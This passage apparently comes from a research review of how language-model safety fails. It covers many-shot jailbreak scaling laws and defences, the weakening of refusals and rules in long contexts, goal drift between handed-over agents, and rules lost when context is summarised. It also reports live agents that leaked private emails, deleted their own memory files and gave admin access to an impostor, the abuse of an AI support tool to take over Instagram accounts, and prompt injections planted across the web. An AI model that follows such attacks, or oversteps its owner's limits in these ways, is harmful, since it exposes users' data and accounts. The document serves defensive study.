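A success rate reveals little when successes are too rare to observe. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, which can rise long before the model actually gives one. On average, it followed a power law:

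−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

- *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after reading the examples, and log is the natural logarithm.
- E is the average over many requests. The minus sign makes the left side positive, and a lower value means a more effective attack.
- *n* is the number of examples.
- *C* sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start.
- *α* sets how fast the model learns from the examples.
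- *K* is a floor that the left side approaches as *n* grows.

Suppose *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With 16 examples, the right side is 8/√16 = 2, so the typical probability of the harmful answer is e^(−2), or about 0.14. With 256 examples, the right side is 8/√256 = 0.5, and the probability is about 0.61. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, because the law averages logarithms.)

The table adds two imaginary defences, one that doubles *C* and one that halves *α*:

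| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Doubling *C* makes the harmful answer thousands of times less likely after one example, but an adversary can cancel this by using four times as many examples. Halving *α* doesn't help at one example, but it squares the number of examples needed for the same effect, from 16 to 256 or from 256 to 65,536. If *α* were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

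These probabilities are realistic only for very short answers, such as "yes" or "no". The probability of a paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely even when the model is almost certain to comply in some form. For longer answers, the law describes the trend, and researchers have to measure the success rate separately.

### Why safety training only postponed the failure

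When *K* = 0, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with *C* setting its intercept and *α* its slope. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce *α*. The model became less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained no examples, but each added example still weakened that protection at about the same rate.

Two experiments trained models specifically against the attack. The first tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to 10 examples and tested it with up to 30. The second used reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 to penalise harmful replies to such prompts. Both raised the intercept again and left the exponent largely unchanged. Neither shifted *K* significantly; such a shift would have limited the attack at any length.

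Postponing the failure can be enough if the prompt needed to cause it no longer fits in the context window. Developers could also shorten the window, but that would make the model less useful for legitimate long documents.

In the one test reported, a simple warning worked much better than examples of refusals. The researchers placed text before and after the incoming prompt to caution Claude 2.0 that it might face a trick. This cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, and the rate also stayed low with shorter prompts. Adding 20 examples of refusals instead reduced the rate only to 54%.

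The 2% figure comes from a fixed attack that was not designed to counter the warning, and Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affected legitimate tasks. The paper's main text says the test questions concerned deception, but an appendix says there were 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix fits the baseline better, because the four rates for 205 examples in the first table average 59%, while the rate for deception alone was 73%.

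### The same law for useful learning

Anil and colleagues tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Its performance on these also followed power laws as the number of examples increased. This suggests that harmful examples may work the same way as harmless ones, rather than through a special weakness that developers might have been able to remove without side effects.

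They also showed mathematically that a much simplified network can produce such a law. One component of the network averages a signal from all the examples and passes the result to the rest. As the number of examples *n* grows, the average stabilises, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. They did not test whether real models work this way.

The similar curves are therefore only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is shared, training that stops a model from learning from harmful examples could also stop it from using helpful examples to learn a company's preferred format or an unfamiliar task.

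Larger models may be more susceptible to this problem. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from the examples and so needed fewer of them. In an older family of models, however, size did not appear to affect learning speed, since a formula with the same exponent at every size fitted the results on two standard tests well.

### Examples as evidence

In a Bayesian account, each example is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Suppose the text can only come from an assistant that refuses harmful requests or one that complies, and each example of compliance doubles the odds that it is the one that complies. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, ten examples make the two about equally likely. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to a million, reaching the same point takes about twenty examples.

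On this account, safety training could lower the starting odds of harmful behaviour, known as the prior, without changing how the model learns from examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* when they compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still shifted the estimated odds almost entirely towards it.

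The same study trained small models from scratch on artificial data, then tuned them to suppress some of what they had learned. Light tuning mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more tuning to suppress the behaviour more thoroughly. Real safety training may therefore fall short partly because there is so little of it compared with pretraining.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, adjusted the account so that each further example counts for less than the one before:

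log odds = b + γ·n^β

Here *b* is the starting log odds, which is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. The probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve: it changes little at first, rises quickly around a tipping point and then levels off. The tipping point, where the log odds reach zero, is at

n* = (−b/γ)^(1/β)

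If *β* is 0.5, making *b* twice as negative quadruples the number of examples needed, much like doubling *C* in the earlier toy case.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted personas such as a narcissist. They also used activation steering, which directly alters the model's internal activity. The formula predicts that steering will add a constant to the log odds and so move the tipping point. The results agreed with this, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and measured tipping points.

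The predictions were for steering strengths the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. This is easier than predicting a model's behaviour at 128 examples from its behaviour at five. They had also chosen tasks they expected a model to master within 128 examples.

A good fit doesn't prove that models reason in a Bayesian way, because a logistic curve with no Bayesian theory behind it fits about as well. Across seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found an average error of 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for their Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law. For a defender, the laws mostly lead to the same conclusion, that lowering the starting probability does not by itself stop the learning.

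### Content or length

A prompt with more examples is also longer, so length might explain part of the effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate length from the number of examples on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that the attack's success depended more on the length than on the number of examples. Harmless examples, and even meaningless text, often worked as well as harmful ones. They concluded that context length is the main factor.

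This conclusion applies to a different kind of attack. Their main experiments put a malicious instruction at the start of every prompt, so they measured how well that instruction worked as the context filled up. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. With the malicious instruction, the success rate peaked at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum, whereas the power law would predict a steady rise.

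The content of the examples clearly matters in other experiments. In the persona tests by Bigelow and colleagues, the answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so the model could not have worked out which to choose from the prompt's length alone. Anil and colleagues likewise found that examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception, however many examples they used.

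Learning from examples and the weakening of refusals in a long context may therefore be separate effects, though a long prompt of harmful examples can produce both. Kim and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. Post-training made it more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones.

### A mitigation that flattened the slope

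*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) got a better result from targeted training than the 2024 study had. It combined two defences on the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first removes the standard role labels from a user's message, so an adversary has to mark made-up assistant replies another way. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations. These include many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal, some with standard labels and some with substitutes, as well as ordinary conversations and harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples.

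The table shows the share of inappropriate answers in per cent, averaged over two AI judges, for the longest attacks tested (28 examples for the third set of questions and 48 for the others):

| Test | No defence | Labels removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
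| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning also worked on the second and third sets, which came from sources not in the training data. It flattened the slope in all four tests and eliminated the downward trend in three. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had failed because their training data included attacks with substitute labels. Without those attacks, the improvement did not generalise beyond the training set.

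Fine-tuning did little harm to useful learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a number task learnable only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, however, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the style.

Removing the labels may work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some attacks failed only because this small model could not interpret the substitutes. Their prompts also did not exceed 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit, whereas Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with 128,000. The shorter limit matters for the first set of questions, where the slope did not quite disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on those questions at about 256 examples,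 or 32,000 tokens.

### Whether current models still show the effect

The later experiments found the same effect in models released after Claude 2.0, but those models date from 2024. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta had reported that fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. The 45.0% and 96.5% failure rates in the table above come from that model with no further defence, so Meta's training had not removed the problem.

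Evidence about newer models is less direct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that some developers have made jailbreaks in general much harder. But a count of successful jailbreaks can't show whether they flattened the many-shot slope, raised the intercept or added filters that block such prompts before the model answers. A test of the slope would have to vary the number of examples while keeping everything else the same.

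### From made-up dialogues to an agent's own history

An agent also works from a long record of earlier behaviour, but it normally produced that record itself, so the record would contain 128 examples of misconduct only if the agent had already misbehaved 128 times. An agent that refuses harmful requests fills its context with refusals, which should make further refusals more likely. In tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, Llama 3.1 8B never gave a clearly inappropriate answer after a long series of harmful requests and refusals, even without the extra fine-tuning.

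Misconduct could still build up if it started small. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after only about eight examples, and an agent on a long task might skip eight minor checks. It is unclear whether skipped checks would spread the way insults did, because the many-shot experiments used unrelated questions and judged text, while an agent's steps depend on one another and have real effects. The figures of 8 and 128 examples therefore can't serve as safety limits for agents.

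A made-up dialogue more closely resembles an agent's history when something else has written part of that history. *History Anchors* (2026), which studies whether agents continue after an unsafe action or return to a safe course, lists several possible sources of the unsafe action: a faulty planning component, a less well-aligned model that shares the agent's log, a component that someone has already jailbroken, or turns that an attacker has forged through prompt injection. The agent then reads another party's conduct as part of its own record, much as Claude 2.0 read the false dialogues.

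Anil and colleagues also conjecture that an agent could learn bad behaviour without an adversary. If it receives rewards from its environment, it might learn within a single long context that cheating earns rewards, and this could override its safety training. They did not test this conjecture.

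## How refusals and goals hold up as the context fills

The conversation tests in earlier sections can't show whether length alone weakens an agent. In AgentLAB and in the tests by Asif and colleagues, extra turns also gave the adversary more chances to adapt. To isolate length, researchers have to keep the harmful request the same and change only the amount of other text in the context.

There are two reasons to expect a longer context to affect refusals and goals. On a long task, a rule given at the start can end up tens of thousands of tokens behind the current step, a problem that *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes for an agent steering a robot arm around an obstacle. Models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this "context rot" and cites reported losses of 13.9% to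 85%. Context rot could make an agent less safe, if a rule loses its influence, or safer, if the agent can no longer complete a harmful task.

### Filler text around harmful tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning would not obscure the effect of length. In the main test, the filler consisted of random tokens placed after the task description. The four models reacted differently:

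| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

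Hadeliya and colleagues report conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate. In the abstract, it drops to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in the results section it only halves, which would leave it at about 40%. Either way, the same filler made Grok refuse less and GPT-4.1-nano refuse more.

The advertised context window was a poor guide to how much text an agent could handle. Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most a twentieth of its window. Performance declined more slowly for both Grok and GPT-4.1-nano when the filler came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the agent's own work. Fiction was the filler that least damaged GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks, and a list of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore did the most damage.

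A block of random tokens is very different from the logs and code that fill a working agent's context. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed most of the models through an outside provider, whose safety filters may have affected the refusal rates. All four models date from 2025. The 2026 studies discussed below include newer models but mostly test them with much shorter contexts.

### Lost ability that looks like safety

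The AgentHarm score falls both when an agent refuses more and when it becomes less competent. Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes the rest perfectly, for a score of 20. With a long context, it refuses 40% and completes a tenth of the work in the other 60%, so its score drops to 6. The lower score makes the agent look safer, although it now attempts three times as many harmful tasks. If its developer then improved only its ability to work with long contexts, the score could rise to 60.

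Grok 4 Fast followed a similar pattern. It refused fewer harmful tasks as the filler grew, but its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks still collapsed. If both scores fall together, the agent has probably become less capable rather than more careful, so interpreting the results on harmful tasks requires the results on harmless ones.

A rise in refusals can also be misleading. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals they recorded had a cause other than safety training. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks fell by half over the same range of filler lengths in which its refusals rose. With 800,000 tokens of filler, it refused less often than with 200,000, but its performance was even lower.

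The refusal rate also includes late refusals, in which an agent made one or more tool calls before declining to continue. For example, an agent might run a harmful search and refuse only when the next step was to post the results on social media. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. In a real deployment, the agent might already have collected private data or sent a message, and refusing would not undo that.

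### Stated and implied aims

A model can also fail to refuse because it does not treat an aim as harmful unless someone states it outright. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared harmful aims that the text stated with the same aims when the text only implied them. They tested 15 models with no added text and with contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not fulfil the harmful aim, using the simplest kind of implied aim:

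| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Implied, no added text | Implied, 16,000 | Implied, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87 | 75 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 84 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 84 | 68 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 91 | 67 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Next | 100 | 57 | 67 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 7 | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of all 15 | 95 | 60 | 46 | 45 |

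On average, implying the aim rather than stating it reduced safety more than adding text did. It lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to 60% before any text was added. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 15 points, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. Results varied widely between models. Thirteen were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text, but three of these changed by five points or less, which could be chance with only 100 requests per condition. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash both improved by 12 points.

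The improvement may not reflect greater caution, because an incomplete or mistaken reply also counted as safe. Fu and colleagues used harmless aims to check whether models could work out what a request implied. GPT-OSS-20B got 95% to 100% of these right, even with 64,000 tokens, while its share of safe replies on the simplest harmful aims fell from 91% to 53%. It could evidently infer an aim in a long context but often failed to refuse a harmful one. The team found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash, but reports no such check for the two models that improved.

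GPT-OSS-120B was safer when it reasoned more. Across all three kinds of implied aim at 64,000 tokens, its safe share was 12% with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests that more effort helps a model recognise harmful aims. At 16,000 tokens, the model worked out the aim but did not recognise it as harmful in 72.7% of cases with low effort and 13.0% with high effort. In the STING tests, however, GPT-5.1 was no safer with high effort than with medium.

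These were chat tests without tools. A long context might also make an agent with the same weakness less able to carry out the aim.

### Length or subject matter

Long documents may also weaken refusals because of their subject matter. *LongSafety*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), pairs 1,543 risky instructions with documents on related subjects that average 5,424 words. All 16 models tested gave fewer safe answers with the document than without it. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because the researchers counted a case with the document as safe only if the model replied safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after.

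GPT-4o was safe 73.7% of the time on the instruction alone. If the document made no difference and the two replies were independent, both would be safe 0.737², or 54.3%, of the time. If the two replies always agreed, the figure would stay at 73.7%. The last column of the table gives this range for three models, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both replies safe | Range if the document had no effect |
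|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8–89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3–73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1–74.2 |

The stricter scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for the other two models.

Lu and colleagues then varied the documents' subject and length separately. With length held constant, four models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families were least safe when the document was relevant to the instruction. Random words and documents on other subjects reduced safety less. In the length test, the Llama models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then changed little. Those 500 words were the passages most relevant to the risky subject, so subject probably mattered more than length for the GPT models.

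### A history of ordinary work

A context full of ordinary tasks can even make an agent safer. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 harmless tasks before a user asked for something harmful. The earlier tasks used the same tools but did not lead up to the harmful request. The table shows how often four of the models avoided harmful action, in per cent:

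| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points. The effect also appeared on AgentHarm tasks, where 20 earlier tasks raised the safety rate by an average of 23 points. Lost ability doesn't explain the improvement, because no model's score on two tests of harmless tool use fell by more than four points after the same number of tasks.

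The agent's own replies in the history seem to matter less for safety than the users' requests. When Sun and colleagues replaced the replies with short agreeable sentences, the models still became safer. Some of that gain was false, because agents with a history full of plain-text answers tended to stop calling tools. Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 35% to 91%, but its score on one of the harmless tests fell from 78% to 50%.

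Sun and colleagues conjecture that ordinary requests activate an "agent persona" that is more cautious about actions. They recommend that developers start each session with 5 to 10 completed tasks already in the context. Without such a history, a malicious user could make the harmful request first. They did not test closed models, and results from 20 short tasks are weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

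### Goal drift

An agent can also drift from its goal even when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and no share served both. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and compares an agent's investments with those it makes when nothing interferes. An agent that normally puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit the goal, but only 60% during the test, scores 0.2.

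In one test, each agent was assigned one of two goals and then shown emails and news articles promoting the other. All four agents drifted from their assigned goal when the system prompt merely stated it. With profit as the assigned goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, or about 90,000 tokens, and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, while emails and articles still promoted profit, it often failed to sell the high-emission shares it already owned. Its score for this kind of drift was 0.72. Arike and colleagues say it kept almost perfectly to its goal for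 more than 100,000 tokens in their most difficult setting, but this is true only of its purchases.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the first test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded goal, they found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o mini.

Newer models then took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the older agent's history included a 32-step temporary goal. An agent that keeps to its goal when working alone may therefore drift when it continues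 another agent's work.

Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the system prompt made clear that its budget included the shares it already held. Each condition had only ten runs, and results varied considerably between runs. A smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

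### Rules that fade or disappear

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep following rules during a long debugging session. The study used harmless formatting rules in place of security rules so that software could check every reply. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% of the time at turn 25, although it still included a required incident number in every reply. Gemma 4 31B followed all the rules throughout the same test.

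Gamage concludes that agents gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. The detailed results are less clear. Mistral mainly stopped following two of the five prohibitions, the bans on bullet points and code blocks. It still almost always avoided the first person and the word "however". Qwen 3.5 often left out one of the required phrases, even at turn 5. The agents read the rules in a file during the second turn, so they might follow rules in a system prompt for longer. It remains to be tested whether agents would stop following a ban on revealing passwords as they do a ban on bullet points.

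A rule can also disappear when the context fills up and the software replaces older text with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then asked them to do what the rule prohibited. None broke a rule while it was still in the context. After the software summarized the history, they broke the rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

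In 81 cases, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 40% of the rules it left out. Losing the rule mattered most for company-specific policies, where violations increased by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database.

Chen tested GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. With the full history of about 5,900 tokens, the model broke no rules. When a summary left out the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. The context was too short to rule out an effect of length at 100,000 tokens, and the summaries were deliberately brief. Across all seven models, restoring the rules after each compaction eliminated the violations and took about 47 tokens.

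### Possible causes

One explanation is that instructions lose influence as more text separates them from the current step. Hadeliya and colleagues' results support this for task performance, which filler reduced more when it came between the task and the agent's work. Gamage also favours this explanation for the fading rules. In that study, however, adding 20 long tool descriptions made two other models break rules more often. Neutral text of similar length accounted for only 38% of this effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it on Llama 3.3 70B.

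Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly by replacing the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. Most agents then drifted much less than after a real temporary phase, and the drift grew only slightly with length. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell shares.

At least for goals, the content between the two points therefore seems to matter more than the distance between them. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found the same for a model's manner. They placed text from a real coding session before questions such as which programming language a model liked best. Compared with filler of the same length, the session made 17 of 23 models answer noticeably less like a formal assistant. The change was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily with length. The study did not test refusals.

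Another explanation is that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, much as the power law for harmful examples describes. Arike and colleagues found that clearing the context while leaving the portfolio unchanged removed the upward trend in drift. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The handover results also fit this explanation, because the newer models continued a course that another agent had set. Gamage's agents may also have copied their own first bullet points, which would make the rule appear to fade with distance.

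Copying can't explain why random tokens changed refusal rates, because random tokens contain no behaviour to copy. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models lose ability in long contexts because their training concentrates on short ones. If safety training has the same gap, models have been trained on few refusals after 100,000 tokens, and their behaviour at that length could depend on how each developer trained them. That would fit the opposite reactions of Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano, but it is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of the same model, only one of them on refusals in long contexts, and comparing them at several lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning against many-shot attacks was similar, but used prompts of at most 8,192 tokens.

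## Failures in live agents and between agents

Benchmarks mostly use simulated tools and tasks that their designers chose. Evidence about agents with real accounts comes from small trials, incident reports and scans of the web. Most of this evidence shows that a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Two weeks with live agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people could message it too. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All six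 used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools and messaging services.

The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. Two agents, Mira and Doug, ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Another agent, Ash, gave a different researcher a list of 124 email records, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to that person. The researcher had described the request as urgent and blamed Ash for an earlier problem. A fourth agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it.

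Appeals to guilt also got Ash to meet some demands. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate and demanded a larger one. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete its entire memory, and it stayed on the server when its owner told it to. According to the case summary, Ash stopped responding to other users, but according to the detailed account, it announced this more than a dozen times and kept replying. The original complaint was true, whereas many attacks rely on false premises.

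In a third case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner. Ash detected the deception in a channel where it had already dealt with the impostor. In a new private channel, where it had no record of that exchange, it accepted the false identity, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

### Where the agents held firm

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused to pass planted instructions on to other agents, whether they came as text, in an image or as fake system messages. A request to forge the sender of an email also failed, even after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis had disclosed private emails but refused to alter them.

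Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was weak. They checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true.

Most of the requests that failed resembled known attacks or obvious wrongdoing, while many that succeeded looked like ordinary requests for help. The deletion of Ash's files is an exception, because it was plainly destructive and only the false identity made it seem legitimate.

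None of this gives a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often they occur, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The participants were also looking for failures, so normal use would probably produce fewer.

The set-up also made failures more likely. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent through services like Discord. The agents also had broader permissions than OpenClaw's defaults. The study doesn't compare the two models, because the researchers didn't try the same attacks on both. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, was the target in both the guilt and impersonation cases.

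### The Instagram account takeovers

A failure in Meta's customer support affected far more people. Its High Touch Support system uses AI to help users regain access to Instagram accounts. Attackers used it to reset the passwords of other people's accounts. Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach began on 17 April 2026 and affected 20,225 people, and that the company discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The newsletter This Week in Security reported that the attackers could read direct messages and see contact details and dates of birth. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). On 1 June a Meta spokesman said the company had resolved the problem.

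The number of victims is uncertain. Meta counted people who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts hackers had probably entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that the real owners may have made some of these resets, so the true figure could be lower. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure.

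It is also unclear how much persuasion contributed. News reports described hackers tricking a chatbot. In a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to verify an email address properly. Both explanations could be correct, since the assistant may have accepted a false claim to an account and the software behind it may have failed to check that claim. The case shows how much damage a support agent can do when nothing verifies its actions. It is weak evidence of how easy the model was to persuade, because an ordinary web form with the same missing check could also have let the attackers in.

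### Planted instructions on the web

Researchers can also look for attacks before they cause harm. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly using a public archive of pages collected in October 2025. They found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. The table sorts them by apparent purpose, and some have more than one:

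| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these injections target programs that collect web pages in bulk, not agents working for a particular user. About 78% were in the site's own content, which suggests that site owners usually put them there. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

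The count is a minimum because the search looked for known patterns and could miss disguised or non-English text. It also missed most pages behind a login and any page that shows an injection only to AI agents.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. It was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for pages with their web code intact. The code may reveal that a passage is hidden, but it also makes the input longer, and 20.3% of the runs with code intact ended in an error. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether they followed the text, not whether an agent would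 have done harm.

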